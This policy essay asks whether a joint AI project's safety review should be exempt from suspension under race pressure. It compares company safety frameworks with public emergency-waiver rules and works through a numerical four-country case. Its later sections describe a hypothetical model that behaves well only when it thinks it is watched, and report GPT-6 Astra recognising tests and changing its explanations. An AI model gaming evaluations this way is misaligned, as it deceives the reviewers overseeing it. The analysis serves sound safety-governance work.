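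These percentages come from an illustrative scenario. Gan takes the 75% risk from the AI Futures Project and sets the strength of the competition so that the laboratories race at 50%. When the risk at full speed is 25%, racing and the common rule differ by only 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main example. Gan's laboratories want a commercial prize and hold back by doing less research throughout the period, whereas a government may want security more than profit, and an exemption may delay deployment by only a few weeks. The partners therefore cannot use the 27% directly to calculate q or r.

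### What people did in an experimental race

All three models assume that competitors calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play an online race game for money. Each participant played a company developing a technology in competition with one other company. In every round, both chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps that also paid more immediately.

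Each race lasted at least five rounds, and every round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize, but a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe. For a winner who had always played unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

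The experiment did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. Participants did not play noticeably safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their scores on a separate test of risk attitudes did not predict their choices.

The more interesting results are exploratory, because the two researchers looked for them after these hypotheses had failed. Across 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the clearest pattern was that people tended to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. Among participants who were level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high when the opponent had just played unsafe.

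The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to unsafe play, but this result was barely significant in one of the two full analyses (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). When a player had just played unsafe and the opponent had played safe, the estimates were in the opposite direction.

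Defenders of an exemption fear that rivals will copy unsafe moves, and an exception would take effect just when the partners thought they were losing their lead. But the experiment cannot establish that one player's unsafe move caused the next, because each choice also reflected everything earlier in the race. A reckless player also could not destroy the opponent's winnings. Someone who shares the danger might respond to recklessness with more care, or with less if being careful no longer seemed to help. Governments also have advisers and time to argue, unlike one person playing a game.

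Fernández Domingos and Han then simulated a population of players using four simple strategies. At the 90% risk level, the most successful strategy began with a safe move and then copied the opponent. This is closer to a safety rule that can be suspended when a rival races ahead than to one that is exempt from suspension. But the strategy did well in a game where a careful player whose opponent raced ahead lost only money, while the partners would be copying conduct that could kill their own citizens.

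### How exceptions erode standards

Williams and colleagues describe how safety standards could fall, even if nobody wanted them to, when AI companies allow themselves to relax safety measures in response to less careful competitors. The least careful developer would set the standard for all of them. If one developer lowered its standards, the others could quickly follow to avoid losing business. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

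The decline could also be gradual. Each developer might accept a small increase in risk that looks harmless on its own, and nobody would be responsible for the total. For example, if the risk started at 5% and rose by a tenth five times in a row, it would reach about 8%.

Two projects with matching exceptions could also cause each other to suspend review by mistake. If both sides' intelligence services have the 20% false-alarm rate used earlier, and their errors are independent, there is a 36% chance that at least one side gets a false warning. If that side suspends its review, it may then meet the other side's condition for suspension. Exempting one side's review from suspension does not prevent the first false alarm, but it stops one suspension from leading to another.

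### Rivals who would race anyway

An exemption can reassure a rival only if the rival pays attention to it. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky says he thinks too many AI developers either don't believe in the risks or are willing to accept them. He therefore rejects the common view that they would all like to slow down and race only because the others do. He expects that these developers would be delighted if Anthropic announced it was slowing down, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to work at the frontier.

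Karnofsky goes further and imagines that everyone who shares his worries stays away from AI companies. He expects that the loss of talented people would slow progress, but only slightly. He had recently joined Anthropic, which his wife co-founded, so he has a large financial interest in the company staying in the race, as the interview discloses. That is a reason for caution about his conclusion, but it doesn't show that he has misjudged the other developers.

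The support for Amodei's essay a year later is weak evidence that more rivals would like to slow down than Karnofsky thought, since they gave up almost nothing by expressing it. Fudenberg and Koh's model also helps explain how Karnofsky could be right about some rivals. The model assumes that firms agree about how dangerous racing is, but a rival that puts the hazard at 2% per period would think it low enough to make racing worthwhile, even if the partners put it at 20% and have good evidence.

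Karnofsky's argument counts more against relying on an exemption to slow the rival than in favour of an exception. He is discussing a company that leaves the race or slows down across the board, whereas a project with an exemption can keep developing at speed and wait only for its review. If the rival will race whatever the partners do, an exception doesn't alarm it, but the partners still need to show that hurrying would stop the rival. Karnofsky also says that getting the risk really low would require rules that everyone has to follow.

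The partners can look for evidence of which kind of rival they face. A rival that has delayed a model after failing its own tests, accepted outside evaluators, or changed its plans when the project changed its own is more likely to respond to the rule. A rival whose leaders dismiss the danger, or that has sped up after others slowed down, is more likely to race regardless.

A project can be better off keeping its safety commitment even if it isn't sure how its rival will behave. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.3, fixing safety at 0.9 remains better for the project unless there is more than about a 69% chance that the rival would take no precautions. In the middle case, the exemption needed an even chance that the rival's haste depended on the rule, assuming that deploying first was certain to stop the rival. If deploying first would work only 90% of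 the time, a 25% chance is enough.

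## How existing safety rules have written the exception

Partners who want to draft or rule out an exception for a close rival can start from existing wording. AI companies have published clauses about careless competitors since 2023, and governments have rules for waiving checks on weapons, medicines and some AI products in an emergency. These texts differ in what triggers the exception, who decides, which checks stay in force and what the public learns.

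### Anthropic's clauses from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the exception to this commitment changed. In the first version, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless the actor was stopped. AI also had to be helpful in preventing the catastrophe. Anthropic would consult governments before acting and make its case publicly as far as possible.

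This wording covers most of the information about the rival that the break-even formula requires. A reckless developer has a high r, an imminent catastrophe implies a high q, and the condition that AI must help with the defence requires s to be above zero. The wording leaves out h, the risk from Anthropic's own model once the company loosened its restrictions.

The second version, in October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic might lower its required protections if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The other developer no longer had to be a bad actor, and Anthropic's model no longer had to help stop it. The exception was now justified on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to an existing danger, rather than that it might prevent a catastrophe, as in 2023. If it lowered its protections, the company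 would acknowledge the overall level of risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

Of the conditions dropped, the one about defence matters most for a joint project. Suppose the rival is almost certain to deploy before the review ends (q = 0.9) and the other figures are those of the middle case. R is then 58%, because it includes the harm from the rival's success as well as the 40% risk that its system causes a catastrophe. If deploying first is certain to stop the rival, the break-even risk equals the expected loss from waiting, 0.9 × 58% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 53%, so a hurried deployment with a 25% risk is better than waiting. If deploying first cannot stop the rival, the break-even risk is about 1%, and the partners should wait. The 2024 wording would allow an exception in both situations.

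Anthropic is not known to have invoked either clause. It could also loosen a requirement by amending the policy, without using either one. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stronger protections, it narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and all staff working under a foreign state's influence. The standard had previously excluded only the most sophisticated staff under such influence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. That may be right, but Anthropic did not have to show that a competitor was close or declare an emergency to make the change. If a simple majority of the partners can amend the rules, a strict test for suspending the review will not protect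 it for long.

### How version 3.0 reversed the default

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version separates the protections Anthropic will provide whatever its competitors do from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. The protections include its existing ones against chemical and biological misuse. The recommendations include making a strong argument, at each level of danger, that the model will not significantly raise the risk of a catastrophe.

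Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) already included an appendix on competitors, which lists the two situations in which the company would still delay. In the first, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It would then delay development and deployment until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believed that it had a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

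A careless rival close behind fits neither situation. The old policy required delay, with an exception, while the new policy's requirement lapses in the circumstances where that exception would have applied. Williams and Freund describe the same reversal. They say Anthropic used to start from strong protections and lower them if competitors had weaker ones, but now starts from weaker protections and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

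The requirement to delay also starts late. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second test is not met if AI research tools only offset a slowdown from other causes. A model could be dangerous in other ways long before it met either test.

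The new wording also shifts the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic needed evidence of a reckless rival before it could relax its rules, whereas now it needs evidence that no rival is close before the strict rule applies. Suppose the partners copied this and took "clear evidence" to mean less than a 5% chance that the rival is close. In the false-alarm example, if intelligence services detect 90% of close rivals, the absence of a warning lowers the chance to 1.4%, which meets that standard. If they detect only 32%, the chance is still 8.6% without a warning, so the partners would never have to delay, even though the rival is usually far away.

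If the partners suspended the review only when the rival was more likely than not to be close, it would take two independent warnings from the better services to suspend it. One warning raises the chance only to 33%, while two raise it to 69%.

### Who decides at Anthropic, and what it must publish

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If the decision depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, must also approve it. A joint project could similarly require more votes for a decision that relies on the rival's conduct than for an ordinary deployment.

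In that case, the company must also publish how its models and protections compare with those of its competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it did to warn the public and seek regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from others. This makes it harder for the company to obscure a large h by comparing itself with a worse competitor.

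Much of this information may arrive after the decision. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, and has 30 days to publish an analysis of an internal model that it judges much riskier than earlier ones. It must get an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for one. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment, and the board doesn't have to wait for them, though Anthropic hopes to change that. In the earlier example, where a rival has a 30% chance of deploying within 90 days, the rival would have about an 11% chance of deploying during a 30-day review. Partners who want an outside opinion before an emergency vote would have to let the reviewers start well before it.

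### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as an answer to several problems. The most important, according to the policy itself, is that if one developer paused to improve its protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

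This argument works better against an open-ended pause than against finishing a review. A developer that waits six weeks and then deploys keeps its staff, customers and influence. The argument applies to a joint project mainly when reviewers have rejected a model and nobody knows how to fix it.

Anthropic had also found its thresholds harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that crossing it was increasingly hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective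 than it would like.

Ambiguous thresholds are a bigger problem when crossing one burdens the developer. Under Anthropic's old policy, crossing a threshold could lead to very costly protections or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. The public record doesn't show that it acted on this incentive. It applied the stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 when it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold, and it published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 even though it thought the model was below the threshold.

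A joint project would have the same incentive, and exempting the review from suspension could strengthen it. If partners in a hurry cannot suspend the review, their remaining option is to influence its verdict, so the exemption is worth much less if they appoint the reviewers.

Anthropic's last reason is that a company may be unable to provide some of the protections it once planned alone. It cites a security standard from the research organisation RAND, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model. RAND called meeting this standard "currently not possible" and said it would likely require help from the national security community. This reason hardly applies to a project that several governments run, since they could provide that help themselves.

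### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. There is a good deal of evidence for this in the older text. The first page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

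Anthropic's defenders can point out that the escape clause was there too, in a footnote, so the commitment had always been conditional. Williams and Freund accept this, and had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But they say the company gave the impression of a binding promise and did not correct people who believed it. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has acknowledged that its biggest change was moving away from an implied commitment to pause unilaterally.

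The two researchers disliked the new version at first but became more positive. They still think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have damaged its reputation and might have led regulators to intervene. A pause would also have shown the public that the company took the danger seriously, while a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding the new reports.

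On balance, Williams and Freund prefer a modest promise that a company will keep. If Anthropic had kept its old promise and used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. That is a fair defence of the new text, but it doesn't resolve the complaint of people who relied on the old one. A government that had contributed researchers and computing power to a joint project because of such a promise would have an even stronger complaint. Drafters can avoid some of this problem by putting the exception in the same sentence as the rule.

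Since the rewrite, Anthropic has been more cautious than its policy requires. In April 2026 it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This is a smaller step than the pause the company once implied, because training and internal use may continue.

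Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, now rejects the idea of "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wants AI development to slow down and proposes legal limits on its speed. But he also opposes stopping altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. If such a state came close to doing so, he would have to choose between these aims, and Anthropic's policy does not specify how. The company may settle more of this soon. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it is preparing a separate policy on how fast AI development should proceed.

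### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and METR

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added a clause that allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause within a day.

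The condition that OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the competitor's would still let OpenAI weaken them substantially. If the competitor's safeguards blocked 10% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's blocked 90%, OpenAI could cut its rate to 11% and still meet the condition. The condition about overall risk would prevent this. OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met that second condition, although the GovAI checks described earlier would help outsiders question its judgment.

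The clause would be of little use to partners who want to deploy first. It applies only after a competitor has released its system, so it cannot justify hurrying to prevent that release. Even then, the condition about overall risk would probably rule out a hurried deployment. In the middle case, if the two risks are independent, the project's hurried system would raise the chance of a catastrophe by 15 percentage points, which is a meaningful increase.

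Anyone copying the clause should check whether it is still current. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical levels. OpenAI still used the existing framework on 1 September to classify GPT-6 Astra. The company's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers its legal obligations, does not replace the Preparedness Framework, since OpenAI calls the latter the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review that a model must pass before advancing to each new stage, which is closer to an exemption than to a wider exception.

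Google DeepMind's wording is the loosest. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company said that some protections benefit society much less unless all relevant developers adopt them. It added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The passage sets no threshold for how many others must do so and doesn't commit Google DeepMind to announcing that it is holding back. Partners could read the same wording as permission to wait for the rival to adopt protections first.

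METR, which helped develop the idea of these policies, suggested in 2023 that they could include an escape clause for a developer whose less careful competitors were ahead or close. The idea was therefore present from the start, not invented later by companies under commercial pressure. But Anthropic's version of the clause widened considerably in a year.

### Emergency waivers for AI products and weapons

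Public rules usually let someone other than the developer decide whether to make an exception. The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before anyone sells or uses certain high-risk systems, including some used in policing and in running critical infrastructure. Under Article 46, a national market surveillance authority can authorise a particular system before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The authorisation is temporary, and the assessment must still be completed without undue delay.

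Article 46 postpones the formal procedure without lowering the standard the system has to meet. The authority must still conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, such as those on risk management, accuracy and human oversight. It must also inform the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If the Commission finds the authorisation unjustified, the authority must withdraw it.

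In an urgent case, such as a specific and imminent threat to people's lives, law enforcement and civil protection authorities can start using a system without authorisation and request it during or after use. If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard all the results. Stopping and discarding the results works for a system that searches camera footage, but it could not undo an attack on a rival's data centres or the rival's response.

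The Act also excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it might not cover an emergency deployment by a joint project. It is more useful to the drafters as a source of wording, especially for the time limit and the duty to finish the assessment.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. With some exceptions, senior officials have to review such weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces use them. They check, among other things, that the weapon's design allows commanders to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and that plans exist to test its reliability. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these requirements, except the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

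Under the directive, officials can waive the senior-level check on whether a weapon works as intended, but not the review of whether it is lawful. The check they can waive is the one the partners want to protect. The decision also stays within one department and needs no public announcement, so outsiders have little idea how often officials have used the waiver. If the partners put a similar clause in a treaty, the other governments would need at least a right to know when it is used.

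The department's AI strategy of January 2026 goes further, telling staff to accept that the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment. In the formula's terms, this assumes that h is below the break-even risk for every system, before anyone has estimated either number. That may be reasonable for software that plans deliveries, where mistakes are limited and correctable. For a system that could cause a catastrophe, it assumes the answer to the question the partners would be voting on. The United States would have 52% of the votes in Forethought's plan, so the other members would want to know whether the US delegates were under the same instruction.

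### Emergency authorisation of medicines

Medicines regulators have the most experience of hurried reviews. In the United States, the health secretary can declare that circumstances justify emergency use of unapproved medical products, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still has to review each one. For ordinary approval, the manufacturer must provide substantial evidence that a medicine works. For emergency use, the FDA needs reason to believe it may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that there is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

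These conditions match the partners' problem quite well. "May be effective" concerns whether the product would help with the emergency, which is s in the partners' case. Comparing benefits and risks requires some estimate of h, and under the condition about alternatives, the regulator must consider other ways of dealing with the emergency. Of the company clauses, only Anthropic's from 2023 required the model to be useful against the danger that justified the exception.

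The FDA also chose which evidence to keep requiring in an emergency, even though it takes time to gather. In October 2020 it told developers of Covid-19 vaccines to follow at least half of the participants in their main trials for two months or more after the last dose. This gave side effects time to appear, and developers could not shorten the wait by spending more money. Pfizer and BioNTech applied on 20 November, after meeting this requirement, and the FDA authorised their vaccine three weeks later. Full approval followed in August 2021, so the emergency review saved about eight months.

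Emergency review can also approve a product that does not work. The FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine for some Covid-19 patients in March 2020 on limited evidence, and withdrew the authorisation 11 weeks later after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work. Regulators could correct this mistake because doctors could stop prescribing the drug. The partners could have a similar safeguard only if they restricted their model to a use they could switch off.

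### What each exception relaxes

The texts that give the clearest terms compare as follows.

| Text | Trigger | Who decides | What stays in force | What the decision-maker discloses | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless actor is about to cause a catastrophe that AI could help stop | Anthropic, after consulting governments | Not specified | Its case, as far as possible | Could suspend or override it |
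| Anthropic, 2024–25 | A competitor is at or near a threshold without equivalent protections | Anthropic | Tests, with weaker protections | The overall level of risk | Overrides it |
| Anthropic, since 2026 | No clear lead, and competitors without strong safety measures | Management, plus the board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Risk reports and basic protections | A comparison with competitors and the reasons for going ahead | Overrides it |
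| OpenAI, 2025 | A competitor has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Tests, and safeguards stronger than the competitor's | The adjustment | Overrides it |
| EU AI Act, Article 46 | Exceptional reasons such as public security | A national authority | The substantive requirements | Notice to the Commission and member states | Postpones it, or briefly suspends it in urgent cases |
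| Directive 3000.09 | Urgent military need | The deputy secretary of defense | Legal review | No public notice required | Suspends it |
| US emergency authorisation of medicines | A declared emergency | The FDA | A review based on less evidence | The authorisation and its conditions | Shortens it |

The clauses companies have written since 2024 mostly relax a model's required protections, but the developer must still find out how dangerous the model is. They are better precedents for a power to override a review's verdict than for one to skip the review. The weapons directive is a closer precedent for partners who want to skip it, because it lets a single official waive the check without telling the public.

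The company clauses also have almost no record of use. Anthropic replaced its clauses before it had publicly relied on them, and OpenAI has not publicly announced an adjustment under its own. Article 46 is too new to have a meaningful record. The FDA, by contrast, authorised hundreds of tests, treatments and vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic. This is good evidence that an independent reviewer can work quickly in an emergency, but the FDA could keep collecting evidence on a product already in use and withdraw it.

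## Choosing a rule and applying it to one case

A project's charter could treat the safety review in at least four ways:

- Absolute rule: the partners can never suspend the review or override its verdict.
- Minimum rule: the partners can shorten the review, but not below a fixed list of tests and a fixed number of days. The verdict still binds them.
- Override rule: the reviewers must finish, but the partners may proceed against the verdict once they have read it.
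- Suspension rule: the partners can suspend the review by the same vote as any other check.

### The case for each rule

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes a good case for the absolute rule. It argues that a state that drops its AI safeguards to win a race gives up control over a manageable risk in return for an uncertain advantage. Under the absolute rule, the partners never have to estimate that advantage in an emergency, and nobody can get the review suspended by exaggerating a threat. This rule is best if most warnings are false, if deploying first would not stop the rival, or if people in a crisis cannot judge their own model.

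The exemption typically fails because a partner leaves. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes contracts that would let an outside supervisor stop an AI company. It acknowledges that these contracts are least binding when they are most needed, because a company facing a costly stop can withdraw or move the work elsewhere. A country that hosts the project's data centres could do the same, then deploy without the review or the other partners.

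The minimum rule suits a review that removes most of the risk early, and outsiders can easily check it by counting days. Anthropic has begun a small experiment of this kind. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that safety research is exempt from the wait and that the company itself decides what counts as safety research. It adds that Anthropic's chief executive wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

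The number of days matters a great deal, since in the middle case a 60-day minimum would leave about half the risk that a 14-day minimum would. The right number can also change after the partners choose it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by METR that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a rival speeds up as much, it will get about twice as far during the same 40 days.

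Under the override rule, the partners at least know what risk they are accepting. The rule works best when the verdict is likely to arrive before the rival deploys, and when reviewers tend to reject models for lack of proof that they are safe rather than because they found a danger. It fails if the people who vote never learn what the reviewers found. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, engineers at its booster manufacturer warned that cold weather could freeze the rubber seals. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall centre, describes how company executives and Marshall managers rejected calls for a delay. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Managers Broke Oldest Rule in the Book* (1986), the official inquiry thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched the shuttle if they had known all the facts.

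Supporters of the suspension rule argue that no drafter can foresee every emergency. Partners who judge the risks correctly can still act as any of the other rules would require, so they should never do worse under this one. Companies have mostly kept this freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that most of their policies promise pauses only in hedged terms such as "may consider", and usually leave the final decision to executives. The rule typically fails when partners suspend the review over a false alarm and deploy a model that nobody has examined.

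### Four partners and one warning

Suppose four countries run a joint project. North hosts the data centres, East borders the rival, and South and West are far from both. Each country has one vote, and an emergency motion needs three. The full review takes 90 days, and the minimum rule would let the countries shorten it to 40. The reviewers will approve the model unless they find a serious fault that the developers cannot fix.

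On day 0, intelligence services warn that the rival may deploy within 90 days. If the warning is true, there is a 30% chance that the rival will deploy in that time. The model has the same numbers as in the middle case, so the rival's deployment would bring an expected loss of 58%. As in the earlier calculation of when to stop reviewing, we assume that deploying first is certain to stop the rival, and this assumption favours hurrying.

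The table shows when the partners could deploy under each rule.

| Day | Risk from the project's system | Absolute rule | Minimum rule | Override rule | Suspension rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | No | No | No | Yes |
| 14 | 19.5% | No | No | No | Yes |
| 41 | 12.8% | No | If the shortened review approves | No | Yes |
| 90 | 7.5% | If the reviewers approve | If the reviewers approve | Yes, even against the verdict | Yes |

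On day 0, the partners have little more than the developers' own account of the model and a kind of warning that is right about one time in three. Only the suspension rule lets them deploy then, and none of them should want to. Even if the warning is true, they would do better to wait until day 41. East thinks the rival's success would be as bad as a catastrophe, but on these numbers even East should want about 16 days of review. Under any of the rules, the partners can add reviewers, approach the rival and ask who produced the warning. If they plan to use the minimum rule, they should decide now, so that the reviewers can run the most informative tests first.

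By day 14, the reviewers have finished the quick tests and found no serious fault. They don't yet know how the model behaves over weeks of use. The rival has not deployed, but this is weak evidence that the warning was false, because even a rival that was close would have had only about a 5% chance of deploying by now. Under the suspension rule, two clean weeks may persuade North to join East, and they would then need only one more vote.

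On day 41, the minimum rule lets the partners deploy if the shortened review has approved the model. If they are sure that the warning is true, they should deploy, because the expected loss is 12.8% if they deploy now and 16.4% if they wait until day 90. But after 41 quiet days, the chance that the warning is true is only about 30%, down from 33%. At that probability, waiting has an expected loss of 10.2%, so they should let the full review continue. The absolute and override rules require them to wait whether or not they are sure.

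On day 90 the reviewers approve the model, and the partners can deploy it under all four rules if the rival has not already deployed. They still may not know whether the warning was true. If the rival has not deployed by then, there is about a 26% chance that it was close all along.

### If the warning is false

The partners cannot tell a false warning from a true one on any of these days, so they need the same rule for both. The table gives the expected loss for each day of deployment.

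| Rival's chance of deploying within 90 days | Day 0 | Day 41 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the warning is false) | 25.0% | 12.8% | 7.5% |
| 10% (one warning, allowing for false alarms) | 25.0% | 14.9% | 12.6% |
| 30% (the warning is true) | 25.0% | 19.5% | 22.7% |
| 60% (the rival is closer than the warning suggests) | 25.0% | 28.2% | 37.8% |

If the warning is false, suspending the review on day 0 adds 17.5 percentage points of risk and gains nothing, while shortening it to 41 days adds 5.3 points. If the warning is true, shortening the review lowers the expected loss by about three points. The partners should therefore shorten it only if the chance that the warning is true exceeds about 63%. With the error rates used earlier, reaching that threshold takes two independent warnings, so a charter with a minimum rule could require both before anyone may propose shortening the review.

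### If the model deceives its testers

Suppose that on day 20 the reviewers find that the model behaves well when it thinks testers are watching and hides some of its actions when it thinks they are not. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes a milder case. In OpenAI's tests of whether GPT-6 Astra could evade oversight, the model began to recognise when testers were watching and changed its explanations to suit the study. Yet on one computer-use benchmark, Astra's rate of misaligned outcomes was 3.4%, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor.

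The partners had put the risk at 17.6% on day 20, and the reviewers now raise it to 40%, partly because the model may have faked its earlier good results. If the warning is true, the rival has a 24% chance of deploying in the remaining 70 days. If the developers can repair the model by day 90 and reduce its risk to 10%, waiting has an expected loss of 21.6%, compared with 40% for deploying at once. Deploying at once would be better only if the rival's chance of deploying in that time were above about 62%.

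The benefit of waiting also depends on how the developers repair the fault. Saunders ranks the evidence that could support a risky deployment, from mathematical proof down to "vibes". He distinguishes understanding a fault deeply enough to prevent all similar ones from merely patching it. For catastrophic risks he considers a patch unacceptable, because nobody knows how many similar faults remain. If the developers only train the model to stop deceiving these particular tests, the risk might still be 30% on day 90. Waiting until then to deploy the patched model would have an expected loss of 36.8%, so the partners would have gained little from the delay.

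Under the absolute rule, the partners cannot deploy the model until the developers repair it. If nobody can repair it, the rival continues its work and the partners need another way to stop it. The rival may have trained a model with the same fault, so the finding could help persuade it to slow down.

The minimum rule also blocks deployment if the reviewers reject the model, but they might feel pressure to give a verdict on day 40 based on tests they no longer trust. A charter should let them cancel a shortened schedule after a serious finding and replace any tests that the model can recognise.

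If a rejection on day 20 ends the review, the partners could use the override rule to deploy on day 21, even though they would have had to wait until day 90 after a clean result. The charter should therefore require the reviewers to finish the remaining tests even after an adverse finding, and require the partners to wait for those tests before deploying.

Under the suspension rule, partners who deployed on day 0 or day 14 would never have made the discovery. They would have given a deceptive model real authority while thinking its risk was 25% or less.

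### A fixed rule or judgement in the moment

The suspension rule can do as well as the other rules only if partners judge both the rival and their own model correctly in an emergency. They are likely to overrate the rival, as American officials did with the German bomb and Soviet missiles, and to underrate the danger of their own project. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Challenger inquiry, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000, or about one loss in 300 years of daily launches.

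Suppose the partners make both errors, treating the warning as certainly true and putting the model's initial risk at 12.5%, half the real figure. They would calculate that another day of review would lower the risk by 0.17 points but that the delay would add 0.18 points to the expected loss, so they would deploy on day 0. When false alarms are taken into account, their real expected loss is 25%, about twice the 12.6% they would face after a full review. A minimum review of 40 days would limit the loss to about 15% even if they made the same errors.

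A fixed rule does worst when the danger is greater than its drafters expected. If the rival has a 60% chance of deploying within 90 days, a full review has an expected loss of 37.8%, and even the minimum rule is worse than deploying at once. But partners who panic at every warning would still do better under the absolute rule unless about half of their warnings were this serious. Once about one warning in five is this serious, the minimum rule is better than the absolute one, even if the partners always use it to shorten the review. Drafters have little basis for assuming a lower share, which is a good reason to prefer the minimum rule.

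Some emergencies will not fit the rule, such as when the rival's system is already attacking the partners' power grids or a fire has destroyed the laboratory the reviewers need. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a supervisor's emergency stop should be brief and that only an independent body should be able to extend it. The partners could put the same limits on emergency use of their model, allowing it only for a few days and a narrow purpose, with the ability to switch it off.

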